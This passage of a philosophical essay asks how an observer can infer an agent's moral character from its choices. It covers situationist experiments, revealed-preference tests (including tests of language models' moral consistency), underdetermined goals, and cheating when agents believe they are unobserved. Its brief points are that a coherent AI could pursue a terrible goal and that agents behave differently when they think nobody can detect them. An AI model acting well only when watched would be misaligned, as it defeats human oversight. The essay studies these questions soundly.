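In *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, Vranas (2004) uses two groups of experiments to defend the claim that most people are fragmented. In the first group, which includes Milgram's obedience experiment and Zimbardo's simulated prison, most participants behaved badly. In the second group, most people behaved well. For example, a woman on a beach or in a restaurant asked a stranger to watch her belongings, and a few minutes later a man walked off with her radio or suitcase. All 18 people who had agreed to watch them ran after the thief and stopped him.

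From such results, Vranas estimates that at least 71% of people are fragmented. He averages the 64% of Milgram's participants who went at least halfway up the shock scale and believed the shocks were real with the 100% of prison guards, which gives 82%. After allowing for the possibility that different people may behave badly in different situations, he concludes that at least 90% of people would behave deplorably in many situations. A similar calculation gives at least 81% for admirable behaviour, so at least 71% of people must belong to both groups.

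This estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on the prison experiment, which has been seriously questioned. Without that experiment, the same method gives a minimum of 59%. The estimate also allows for different people behaving badly in different situations, and the size of that allowance is partly a guess. If everyone who behaved deplorably in one such situation did so in all of them, and likewise for admirable behaviour, the minimum would be only 33%. More people than that might still be fragmented, but the experiments wouldn't show that most are.

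It is also debatable whether the people who stopped the thief were admirable or just kept their word. When the woman on the beach asked only for a light, 4 of 36 people intervened. Vranas replies that following the thief and shouting would have kept the promise, and that stopping him meant risking a fight.

Some critics argue that only everyday behaviour is relevant to character, so it doesn't matter what someone would do in a prison experiment. Vranas answers that extreme circumstances sometimes excuse behaviour, as when someone betrays a secret under torture, but that inexcusable behaviour counts wherever it happens. He asked 32 students whether it would matter to them if a friend would inexcusably refuse them easy help in some very unlikely emergency. All but six thought it was relevant to the friend's character. Vranas's answer is reasonable, but it makes almost any favourable judgement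 impossible to justify, since nobody can test X in every kind of extreme situation.

### Whether good conduct can make up for bad

Vranas's claim that fragmented people are indeterminate is harder to accept. He compares such a person to a lake with many hot areas and many cold ones. It would be misleading to call the lake lukewarm, and he thinks it would be just as misleading to call someone who does many terrible and many wonderful things a middling person.

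On an averaging view, character works like a student's grades, so enough A's can make up for some C's. Vranas objects that someone could then murder their mother, do many similar things and still count as good. On a rival impurity view, deplorable behaviour in many situations makes a person bad, whatever else they do. Vranas finds this too harsh on someone whose wrongs are fairly mild and whose good deeds are extraordinary.

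Vranas admits that his own view has a counterintuitive result too. He imagines Schitler, a dictator who orders the murder of millions but behaves admirably in a large variety of situations, for example by risking his life to save strangers. On Vranas's view, Schitler isn't bad. Vranas offers a fallback on which people who do extremely deplorable things in many situations are bad, but other fragmented people are indeterminate.

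A fragmented person is indeterminate on Vranas's view and bad on the impurity view. Under either view, then, if X is probably fragmented, X is probably not good. Only the averaging view would let X be both fragmented and good. An observer who sums up X's character in a single average score already relies on something like the averaging view.

### Whether we can pick out the exceptions

Vranas argues that we should treat a person's behaviour in different situations as approximately independent, so learning how someone acted in some situations should hardly affect what we expect of them in others. This would make it hard to recognise the people who aren't fragmented, if most people are. He contrasts this with eye colour, since most people don't have green eyes but we can easily tell who does.

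He cites low correlations as evidence. In a 1936 study of 307 college students, punctuality in six situations, such as coming to class and coming to breakfast, correlated at .19 on average. A ten-week study of 63 undergraduates found average correlations of .08 for conscientiousness and .05 for friendliness. He says we can predict what our friends will do because we keep seeing them in the same few situations.

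If a person's behaviour in different situations were completely independent, observing them in a few situations would barely change the probability that they were fragmented. Vranas proves a theorem to support this. He says he has no rigorous argument for cases where behaviour is only approximately independent, but he thinks it would be strange if small correlations made a large difference.

A series of decisions can be strong evidence of honesty even when any two of them are only weakly correlated. Suppose again that 10% of officers refuse 98% of bribes and the rest refuse 70%. The correlation between any two of an officer's decisions is then about .04, lower than any of those averages. Yet ten refusals raise the probability that the officer is honest from 10% to 76%, and twenty raise it to 99%. Vranas's condition applies to any number of situations taken together, and low correlations between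 pairs don't establish that it holds.

Vranas could reply that ten bribes at one counter count as a single situation, because he deliberately treats very similar situations as the same one. His correction to the Spearman-Brown formula also implies a limit on what we can learn from a single setting. This reply seems right about the evidence most people have about each other. It is less convincing against an observer who sets out to test X in twenty different settings, although few observers could manage that.

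Vranas also cites a 1930 study by Hartshorne and others that did average over different tests. It combined 23 honesty tests into one score, and smaller sets of tests into scores for cooperation, inhibition and persistence. The correlations between these scores ranged from .049 to .361. This is evidence that honest children weren't much more cooperative or persistent than other children, which supports Vranas on overall character. But the study compared different traits, so it doesn't show that a score on 23 honesty tests would fail to predict honesty on 23 others.

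In *Getting to know you* (2019), the philosopher Evan Westra is more optimistic about everyday judgements of character. Westra accepts that people judge strangers badly, often from a face or a single act, but compares testing their judgement this way to testing someone's eyesight in the dark. A review of 263 samples, covering 44,178 people, found that judges agreed more about someone's personality when they knew that person intimately. Siblings and romantic partners usually see a person in different situations, but their judgements still tend to agree. Westra argues that this would be surprising if each had learned only how the person behaves in a few familiar situations.

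Westra's later paper, *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment*, looks at personality traits that are closer to morality. Different judges' ratings of the same person correlated at .40 for agreeableness, which includes altruism and modesty, and .44 for conscientiousness, which includes dutifulness. Westra treats this as only indirect evidence about moral character, since some of the questions are about manners or popularity rather than morality.

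These findings suggest that the observer should ask people who know X from different settings, such as a colleague, a landlord and a sister. If ratings from any two such people correlated at .4, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the average of four would correlate at .73 with the average of four others. Even a high correlation could mean that the judges are all repeating the same reputation, though, since people who know X well may have talked to each other about X.

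Agreement among judges is also weak evidence against Vranas. Few of them will have seen X in a situation like Milgram's experiment, and they may agree about who is kinder than whom without knowing whether anyone is good. Vranas gives an example in which 70% of people are indeterminate, 21% are in between and at most 9% are good. Someone who is better than 80% of that population need not be good.

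### From overall character to single virtues

Vranas says that his thesis is about overall character, not traits such as honesty or courage. To apply it to honesty, we would have to show that most people would be admirably honest in many situations and deplorably dishonest in many others. His main experiments don't show this, because they are about harming and helping people. In the cheating studies, many people lied for small rewards, but few of us would call lying about a coin toss deplorable.

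His view that good conduct can't make up for bad is more plausible for a single virtue than for a whole person. For example, an observer can conclude that the scientist who fabricated data isn't honest without deciding whether the scientist is bad, indeterminate or in between overall.

Westra gives the similar example of torturing a puppy, which is good evidence of cruelty because it is rare and strongly linked to the trait. Honesty cannot be established as quickly. Refusing a bribe is usually just what duty requires, and many dishonest officers refuse bribes most of the time.

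A lack of varied evidence weakens judgements of honesty as much as judgements of overall character. Vranas recommends replacing judgements of character with local ones, such as that someone is good insofar as they are regularly nice to their colleagues, though he adds that moods can make even these unreliable. A few hundred refusals of bribes of different sizes, under different supervisors, could justify saying that X refuses bribes at the counter, but not that X is honest.

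## What a coherent pattern of choices reveals about values

Psychologists call people consistent if they show the same trait in different situations, while economists call a set of choices consistent if a single ranking of outcomes could have produced all of them. Suppose X admits a woman without papers when this costs the family $5, but turns a similar woman away when it would cost $50. Someone counting merciful acts would record one success and one failure. An economist would see no inconsistency, since X may value this kind of mercy at between $5 and $50.

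Economists infer what an agent values from the options it picks, a method they call revealed preference. An observer could use it to check whether the agent's trade-offs are consistent with one another.

### The axiom and Afriat's theorem

If X buys A when B costs no more, X directly reveals a preference for A over B. Choices can also reveal a preference indirectly, through a chain. If X picks A over B and B over C, X has revealed a preference for A over C without ever choosing between them. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if X has revealed a preference for A over B, directly or indirectly, X never buys B when A is cheaper.

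Suppose X has up to $20 a week to spend on detained travelers and buys one crate of supplies each week.

| Week | Food | Blankets | Medicine | X buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $10 | $30 | Food |
| 2 | $30 | $20 | $10 | Blankets |
| 3 | $10 | $30 | $20 | Medicine |

No two of these weeks contradict each other, but the three together violate the axiom. X preferred food to blankets in week 1 and blankets to medicine in week 2, so X should prefer food to medicine. In week 3, however, X bought medicine although food was $10 cheaper. Indifference can't explain these choices, because X paid extra each time.

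In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices like these satisfy GARP exactly when some stable ranking could have produced them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives the theorem in its modern form. Write $x_t$ for what X buys in week *t* and $p_t$ for that week's prices. The choices satisfy GARP if and only if we can find a value $u_t$ for each purchase and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each week such that, for every pair of weeks *s* and *t*:

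$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

In week 1, blankets cost $10 less than food, so the right-hand side is $-10\lambda_1$ and blankets must have a lower value than food. By the same reasoning, week 2 implies that medicine has a lower value than blankets, and week 3 implies that food has a lower value than medicine. No set of values can satisfy all three conditions.

If X had bought food in week 3, the values 3 for food, 2 for blankets and 1 for medicine would fit X's choices, but so would 100, 2 and 1. As Andrews points out, many rankings can fit the same finite set of choices. The theorem shows only that a ranking could have produced the choices, so X may not have consulted one.

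### Giving money away and ending a war

Economists developed the axiom for shoppers' choices, but it applies to any choice that trades one thing for another at a set rate. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied it to generosity. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. In one task, a token was worth one point if the student kept it and two if they gave it away. Each point was worth ten cents. Each student completed eight or eleven such tasks with different exchange rates.

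Eighteen students broke at least one of the axioms that Andreoni and Miller tested, but only three did so seriously. Economists measure how serious a violation is by how far they would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove the contradictions. A score of 1 means the budgets would have to shrink negligibly or not at all. The least consistent student scored 0.83, while X's three purchases would score 0.5. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated students who chose at random broke the axioms over eight tasks, and 95% did over eleven.

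In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues gave 1,745 people a harder case. A country was certain to win a war, but bombing enemy civilians would end it sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In one version, 6 million soldiers would die if every civilian was spared, while killing 4 million civilians would save almost all of the soldiers. People could also choose a compromise, such as killing 2 million civilians to save 3 million soldiers.

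Each participant judged 21 versions, in which each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. They then judged all 21 again with a different account of who had supported the war or volunteered to fight. Depending on the account, 71% to 78% of participants never violated GARP. Simulated participants who answered at random typically violated it 61 times. Even among real participants who chose compromises, about six in ten had no violations.

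Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has a system for weighing moral values against each other. This challenges the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory, in which an emotional alarm against harming people competes with reasoning about how many lives can be saved. Greene replied that his theory doesn't rule out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that the theory still has no mechanism that would make a long series of compromises consistent.

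However, someone who followed the cruder rule of always choosing the midpoint between the two extremes would also satisfy GARP, because the midpoint always gives the largest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. That person wouldn't have to weigh anything. The participants' average answers changed with the number of soldiers each death would save, so this rule can't explain the results as a whole, but it could explain some individuals' perfect scores.

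Another check in the same study comes closer to testing for good moral judgement. Guzmán and colleagues assumed that people who choose to take part in a war should bear at least as much of the harm as people forced into it. They found that 69% of participants never sacrificed more of either group, soldiers or civilians, when its members were unwilling than when they were willing. GARP can't detect this, because someone who sacrificed more people when they were unwilling could satisfy it just as well within each account of the war.

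### Testing language models

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2025), the economist Avner Seror reports a similar test, run in October 2024 on 39 language models that have since been replaced by later ones. The models rated how far they agreed with five statements, including that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. They answered freely in the first of 161 rounds. In each of the other 160, they had to pick one of 100 ready-made sets of answers, drawn so that moving one answer closer to what a model preferred usually meant moving another further away.

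Seven models were more consistent than at least 95% of simulated models that picked at random. We would expect about two of the 39 to do this well by luck, so the result is probably not just chance. But a model can be far more consistent than a random one and still contradict itself often, and Seror says that the models were not rational in the GARP sense. The test may have caused some of the contradictions, because its 100 options might not have included the one that a consistent model would have picked.

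In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, met a simpler requirement, transitivity: a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C should judge A worse than C. Between January and April 2026, the models compared violations of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and not hurting people physically. Each model answered 12 sets of comparisons, and each set contained all 21 possible pairs.

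In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's favored answer for every pair. The model gave each of those answers a probability of at least 90% in only 8 sets. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Wasson and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning, so the results might improve if the models could think before answering. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the results of revealed-preference tests on language models depend on the prompt, the model version and the subject.

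Averaging a model's answers can create order. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear moral ranking, but for three of those four, the ranking didn't match the one in any single set.

| Comparison | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying worse than theft | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Theft worse than disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
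| Lying worse than disloyalty | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the original order, the model's judgements form a cycle: lying is worse than theft, theft is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than lying. In the reversed order, the cycle is reversed too. Yet the averages give a consistent ranking, with lying first, theft second and disloyalty third. An observer who averages X's decisions to cancel out accidents should therefore check them for contradictions first.

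### Coherence without virtue

In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 40 of the 176 students kept every token in every task. Their choices satisfied GARP because a ranking that counts only one's own money explains them all. An extra task tested for jealousy by letting students reduce the value of everyone's points, including their own, when someone else was due to get far more. Andreoni and Miller found that 23% had jealous preferences that were still coherent enough for economic theory.

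A corrupt officer who takes every bribe above $50 and refuses every smaller one chooses coherently, so a coherent pattern of choices doesn't show that an agent is virtuous. Andrews makes the same point about AI systems, writing that "coherence is not sufficient for good behavior", because a system could consistently pursue a terrible goal.

X's twenty refusals would also pass the test, but they could hardly have failed it, because someone who always puts the same consideration first, whatever the sacrifice, never reveals a contradictory preference. In the war study, 367 people gave the same extreme answer in all 42 cases, so they were certain to satisfy GARP. An observer can learn something from the axiom only in cases where X's choices change as the sacrifice changes.

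### Virtue without apparent coherence

The economist Amartya Sen gives an example of a person who seems to contradict herself. At dinner, she can take the last apple in the basket or have nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, point out that these choices break most of the standard consistency conditions. She turns down the apple in one case and takes it in the other, although she could have taken it or had nothing both times.

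Suppose a person takes an apple when there are two in the basket but declines when there is only one. Her behaviour makes sense once we know that she doesn't want to deprive anyone else of the last apple. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

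A chooser can also learn something from the available options. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered cocaine as well. At the border, X might accept a cup of tea from a traveler but refuse it from one who also offers an envelope of cash, because the cash suggests that the tea is part of a bribe. A log that recorded only "tea" and "no tea" would leave this out, like the log of expired permits.

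Bossert and Suzumura repair the test by listing the options that a norm forbids in each situation and applying the axiom only to the rest. If taking the last apple is forbidden, choosing nothing doesn't reveal a preference for nothing over an apple, so the contradiction disappears.

This works for any norm, so an observer could make X's choices perfectly consistent by inventing a norm that forbids everything X didn't choose. Describing the options more finely carries a similar risk. "An apple when there are two" is arguably a different option from "the last apple", but if every option is unique to its occasion, no two choices can ever conflict. So the observer should also decide in advance which norms to use and how to describe the options.

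### One pattern, many possible goals

Even a perfectly coherent record of choices would reveal an agent's values only if the agent is good at acting on them. Revealed preference theory assumes that people choose what they rank highest. But people give in to temptation, misjudge risks and forget things, so an observer has to infer both what the agent wants and how well the agent pursues it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that conduct alone can't settle both. They represent an agent's goals as a reward function *R*, which gives every possible action in every situation a score. A planner *p* is whatever turns those goals into conduct, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the agent's conduct, π, if:

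$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any conduct and any goals, there is some planner (a rule that turns goals into conduct) that makes the two fit. For example, a planner that ignores the goals and always produces the agent's conduct fits whichever goals we choose. The agent's goals are therefore underdetermined, meaning that the same observations fit several incompatible explanations. More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

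Suppose X refuses bribes on ordinary nights but takes one whenever X's child has a fever. At least five explanations fit.

| What X wants | How X pursues it |
|---|---|
| To be just, above all | Well on ordinary nights, but panics when the child is ill |
| The child's health first, then justice | Always chooses the best option |
| Nothing | Acts from fixed habits |
| To do exactly what X does on each kind of night | Always chooses the best option |
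| To be unjust, above all | Badly on ordinary nights, but well when the child is ill |

An observer would take only the first two explanations seriously, and they lead to different verdicts. The first is that X is a just person who sometimes lacks self-control. The second is that X has self-control but values the child's health more than justice. Aristotle would take regret as a sign of the first. But an apology is also conduct, and someone could extend the second explanation to cover it, for example by supposing that X wants to seem ashamed.

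Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible explanations over the last three, strange as those are. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce X's conduct. Beyond that, the third explanation needs little more than an instruction to ignore all goals, and the fourth needs little more than a rule that awards a point for each thing X does.

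A realistic explanation must also include details such as how ill the child must be before X panics and how strongly panic affects X's judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details make the explanation longer, though they don't prove it. The fifth explanation is about as simple as the first, because it reverses both X's goals and X's way of pursuing them, and the two reversals cancel out. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

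### Assumptions that narrow the field

People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and say that people can't get them from observing conduct alone.

Machine learning researchers often assume that agents make random mistakes but are more likely to choose options that serve their goals. In one version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Suppose a just officer values refusing a bribe at 1 and accepting it at 0, while a greedy officer has the opposite values. The just officer then refuses 73% of the time and the greedy one 27%, the same rates as Ana and Ben with the harder bribe. The just officer is about 485 million times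 as likely as the greedy one to refuse twenty bribes in a row. Without the assumption, a greedy officer who always acts against their own goals would explain the twenty refusals equally well.

People's mistakes are often systematic, which can mislead an observer. If X wants the money but wrongly believes that every bribe is a trap, X will refuse all twenty, and the calculation will wrongly identify X as just with high confidence. An observer could allow for mistaken beliefs, but only by assuming which mistakes are likely. These assumptions also vary between observers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

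We can still reasonably dismiss the idea that X longs to be unjust and keeps failing, because we have good reason to think people don't work that way. That reason rests on our beliefs about people in general, so it would be weaker for an unfamiliar kind of agent. It also doesn't rule out an officer who wants money but sensibly fears prison. Such an officer has common goals and reasons soundly, so to rule this out, an observer would need to change what X stands to lose and see whether X still refuses.

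## Telling virtue from fear, reward and reputation

In Book II of the *Republic*, Plato describes a way of changing what someone stands to lose. Glaucon tells Socrates about the ring of Gyges, which lets a shepherd become invisible at will. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He says both would steal and kill as they pleased, because people are just only when they can't safely be unjust.

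Glaucon doesn't believe the case he makes against justice. He makes it as strong as he can because he wants Socrates to refute it by proving that justice is worth having for its own sake. He imagines a perfectly unjust man who never gets caught and whom everyone thinks just, and a perfectly just man whom everyone thinks unjust and who is tortured to death as a result. Glaucon says the just man must lose his good name because people would otherwise give him honours and gifts, and nobody could tell whether he cared about justice or about those rewards.

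So Glaucon can check whether someone chooses just acts for their own sake, as Aristotle later required, by taking away every other reason the person might have for choosing them.

### Why the same conduct can have different motives

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. Honest prices are also good for business, so charging them doesn't show whether he cares about honesty. Kant goes on to say that experience can't establish with certainty a single case in which someone acted purely from duty, because even after the most searching self-examination, people can't rule out that hidden self-love was the real cause.

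Even if Kant is right that an observer can't be certain of X's motive, the observer can still find out that some motives are much more likely than others.

In *The Possibility of Virtue*, the philosopher Miguel Alzola (2012) objects to inferring character from conduct at all. He argues that different traits can produce the same behaviour, which he calls observational equivalence. For example, people can say "thank you" without being grateful, or be grateful without saying it. One of Hartshorne and May's honesty tests recorded whether a child would lie to keep another child out of trouble. Alzola points out that loyalty can also affect this choice, so a lie may be weak evidence of how honest the child is.

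Alzola uses this argument to defend virtue against the situationists, since people who behave badly in an experiment may still have the virtue in question. But the argument also makes good behaviour weaker evidence of virtue. Alzola accepts this and concludes that psychologists can't infer virtues from overt behaviour.

People with different motives may act alike in the same circumstances, but they often choose differently when the circumstances change. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that someone who follows rules mainly to avoid punishment will cheat when they think they can get away with it. Alzola says that researchers have to observe people in different situations to judge which trait explains their behavior.

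### Changing one condition at a time

An observer can therefore change one of X's incentives and see whether X still refuses, much as the logbook cases separated honesty from obedience. Suppose an inspector looks for bribes, and officers caught taking them go to prison. The post also pays a $30 bonus to any officer who reports a $20 bribe instead of taking it, and X's colleagues gossip about who takes money. Four officers, each with a single motive, would all refuse the bribe, but they would react differently if the incentives changed.

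| What changes | Cares about justice | Fears prison | Wants the bonus | Wants a good name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The inspector can't detect bribes | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| The post stops paying the bonus | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Nobody but the inspector will hear of it | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
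| The bribe rises to a year's salary | Refuses | Accepts if it is worth the risk | Accepts | Accepts if it is worth the shame |
| No inspector, no bonus and no gossip | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The last row is needed because real officers have several motives at once. Suppose X fears prison and also wants a good name, and either motive is enough to make X refuse. X will still refuse if only the inspector leaves or only the gossip stops, and so would pass both tests without caring about justice. To detect this, the observer has to remove all the incentives together, as the ring does. Removing them one at a time is still useful, because an officer who gives way after one is removed has revealed what was holding them back.

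A test in which the agent expects no detection can be more informative than a long record of other choices. Suppose honest officers and cautious, corrupt ones are equally common, and both refuse 98% of bribes at the counter. Then the probability that an officer is honest stays at 50%, however many bribes he refuses there. But suppose the cautious officers refuse only 20% of bribes they think nobody can detect, while honest officers still refuse 98%. One refusal of an apparently undetectable bribe raises the probability that the officer is honest to 83%, and a second raises it to 96%.

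This works only if X believes that nobody can detect the bribe. If half the cautious officers suspect a trap and behave as they do at the counter, the first refusal raises the probability to only 62%. The observer also has to see what X does without X suspecting it, which usually means deceiving X. Psychologists who study cheating have the same problem, and some have found ways around it.

### Appearing fair without being fair

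The psychologist Daniel Batson asked whether people want to be fair or only to look fair. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reports three small experiments with 80 female students. Each student had to divide two tasks between herself and another participant. One task was dull, and the other was easy and could earn a raffle ticket for a $30 prize (Sie, 2015, *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*). The student decided alone, and the researchers told her the other participant would never know that anyone had chosen.

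In the first experiment, 16 of 20 students gave themselves the better task. Afterwards, they rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 9 is the most moral. The other four, who took the dull task, rated theirs at 8.4 on average.

In another version, the researchers told students that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, and left a coin they could flip. Ten of 20 students flipped it, and nine of those ten got the better task. The chance of a fair coin favouring at least nine of ten flippers is about 1%. If five of them won the flip, four of the five who lost must have ignored the result. Yet according to Sie, the students who flipped the coin rated their choice at 7.11, compared with 3.56 for those who didn't.

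Batson and his colleagues then told people that the other participant would find out how the tasks had been divided. Concern for reputation raised the share using the coin to 80%, but the results were no fairer. In another version, a poor performance on the dull task could lead to electric shocks. Only 30% used the coin, and everyone took the better task.

To check whether the cheats had confused which side of the coin meant what, the researchers labelled the sides and secretly watched through a small gap in the paper covering a window. People still cheated, and those who did rated their choice at 5.56, higher than the 3.89 given by people who simply took the better task. When the researchers hung a mirror in the room, the results of the coin flips were fair.

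The mirror experiments show a limit of Glaucon's test. Someone wearing the ring can hide from everybody else but still knows what they have done, and may behave well to keep a good opinion of themselves. Wanting that good opinion doesn't always lead to better conduct, though. *Moral Hypocrisy*, a 1999 paper on the experiments, reports that when nobody had mentioned fairness beforehand, participants who became more self-aware adjusted their standards to fit their behaviour. Four of them said that giving themselves the better task was the most moral thing to do.

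*Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) concludes that these experiments provide little evidence of moral integrity, the desire to actually be moral, and considerable evidence of moral hypocrisy, the desire to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. The groups were small, however, and taking the better task may not be wrong. Sie imagines someone who kneels to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries and notices an expensive bracelet on the ground. If a second helper arrives a moment later, few people would think that the first has to toss a coin for it. She suggests that the researchers created the impression of an obligation by bringing up fairness. This reasonably defends the students who openly took the better task, but not those who flipped the coin and ignored the result, since they also misled people about how they had decided.

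It is also unclear when they decided to cheat. Some may have meant to obey the coin and changed their minds when they lost, which looks more like weakness than hypocrisy. Others seem to have planned to cheat from the start. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy*, ran three studies with 256 people using a dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money with another. People would let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result.

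### A randomizer that always gave the worse task

*Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019) reports three online studies with 1,151 participants in total, including one in which the researchers could identify individual cheats. Each participant divided two sets of arithmetic problems, one taking 5 minutes and the other 20, between themselves and a partner. They could take the short set, take the long one or leave it to chance. In two studies, those who left it to chance flipped their own coin. In the other, they used a computer program that always gave them the long set, so anyone who used it and then started the short set had cheated.

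| How chance decided | Participants | Left it to chance | Of those, did the short task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own coin (Study 1) | 218 | 46% | 68% |
| Rigged program (Study 2) | 326 | 72% | 88% |
| Own coin (Study 3) | 607 | 40% | 69% |

About half the people who flipped a coin should have won the short task honestly, so the coin results imply that somewhat fewer than four in ten of those who lost cheated. With the rigged program everybody lost, and nearly nine in ten cheated. The higher rate is surprising, because a program is less private than a coin. It may be partly because Dong and colleagues made sure these participants knew they could cheat, by explaining that they would have to start their assigned task themselves. Some may also have doubted that the program's choice was random.

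Twenty-eight of 233 people did the long task when they could have started the short one, though Glaucon would have predicted that nobody would. However, his ring makes its wearer completely safe, whereas these people may have suspected that the researchers could see what they did. Dong and colleagues found some support for this explanation. People who said that being moral was important to them cheated less with the program, but no less when they flipped a coin in private.

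The researchers also told some participants that they were more moral than most people. In the largest study, 51% of these participants took the long task or left the choice to chance, compared with 43% of those told they were about average. Once they had flipped the coin, they were just as likely to cheat as the other group. An officer's pride in being honest may therefore be better evidence of how they act at the counter than of how they act in the storeroom.

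### When keeping money isn't selfish

People who take the money in these experiments may do so out of need rather than selfishness. In *The pitfalls of pay-to-play morality*, Carlson and Crockett (2024) invited 1,384 online workers in the United States to make decisions about giving to charity, and asked about their motives. According to Sun and Schwitzgebel, 47% gave financial need as their main motive for keeping a bonus payment instead of donating it. Some were unemployed or homeless, or were struggling to pay medical bills.

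People could falsely claim that they kept money out of need, but other evidence makes the claim more credible. *The pitfalls of pay-to-play morality* reports that standard methods of encouraging generosity didn't work on the workers who said they were in need, which is what one would expect if they couldn't spare the money. A separate group of 140 judges agreed that keeping money out of need was not selfish.

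Financial need may also have affected the study by Dong and colleagues. In the largest of the three, both tasks paid 80 cents, or $9.60 an hour for the short task and $2.40 for the long one. Someone who lives on such jobs has a good reason to want the short task, though that doesn't justify lying about a coin flip.

Suppose two officers take the same bribe, one with a hungry family and one with savings. Both have broken the rule, but only the second has shown that they would break it for a small luxury, such as a better watch. The observer should therefore describe what X's family would go without if X refused the bribe, rather than its value in dollars. Accepting a bribe is still worse than keeping a bonus, because X owes the other travellers fair treatment, while the worker didn't owe the charity a donation.

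### Players who may not be choosing as themselves

If X is a character in a video game, the player may have motives no real officer would have. Some players choose as they would in life, some as suits their character, and some whatever the game rewards. A player who takes every bribe in *Papers, Please* may think that a corrupt officer makes a better story.

*Playing with Ethics* (2010) begins its discussion of role-playing games with the ring of Gyges, presumably because players can do as they please without fear of reprisal. Many players behave well anyway. In *Mirrored morality* (2012), 75 people filled in a questionnaire about their moral values and played the first act of *Fallout 3* while researchers recorded their decisions. Most made moral choices and treated the game's characters much as they would treat real people. *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames*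 (Formosa, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) cites player data from *Mass Effect 3*, in which 64.5% of players took the heroic path and 35.5% the ruthless one.

Good behaviour in a game may have little to do with the player's own morals. According to an article in The Conversation, *Fallout 3* notifies players whenever they gain or lose karma, which affects how helpful other characters are. A player might be kind to gain karma, or because they have decided to play a do-gooder. *Playing a better me* (Consalvo, Busch and Jong, 2016) draws on interviews with about two dozen players and describes them as rehearsing their ethos through their choices. If some players are rehearsing to become the person they would like to be, their choices are better evidence of their ideals than of how they usually behave.

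Even a character who looks like the player may not make the choices the player would make in life. *You're Just Gonna Be Nice* (2023) mentions research in which women were more likely to create a character who looked like them, but less likely to have that character make the romantic choices they would make themselves.

Researchers can test whether players are responding to a score by changing the score while keeping the choice the same. Formosa and colleagues did this with *The Great Fire*, a game about a 1940s cinema usher who has to deal with a vengeful psychopath. A meter at the top of the screen showed how good or evil the player had been. Some players saw sensible scores and others saw the reverse. Kicking a harmless dog, for example, earned 15 points of evil in the sensible version and 15 points of good in the reversed one.

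In a group of 89 players, those with the sensible meter more often chose the options that most people find intuitively right, so the labels influenced some choices. According to Neuroscience News' *Gaming Our Morality*, players mostly ignored the meter when the right choice was clear and relied on it when the choice was ambiguous. About 10% tended to choose whatever might help them win.

Formosa and colleagues interviewed 25 players in small groups and found that a sensible meter encouraged people to treat it as a moral guide, while a reversed one encouraged them to treat it as a score. Someone who follows the meter in a hard case may therefore be looking for advice rather than playing for points. An observer could check this by offering the same choices without a meter, as the researchers did with another 42 students. In every case but one, most of those students chose the intuitive option.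 They split evenly on whether to kill a man to save three strangers.

To find out whether a player is acting a part, which removing the score doesn't reveal, the observer could give the same player a saintly character and then a corrupt one. If the player's choices change with the character, the player is acting, and those choices are poor evidence of what the player values. The observer could also ask players beforehand how they intend to play, because a player who has done something shameful can easily claim afterwards that they were only playing a villain.

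### What X says, feels and hesitates over

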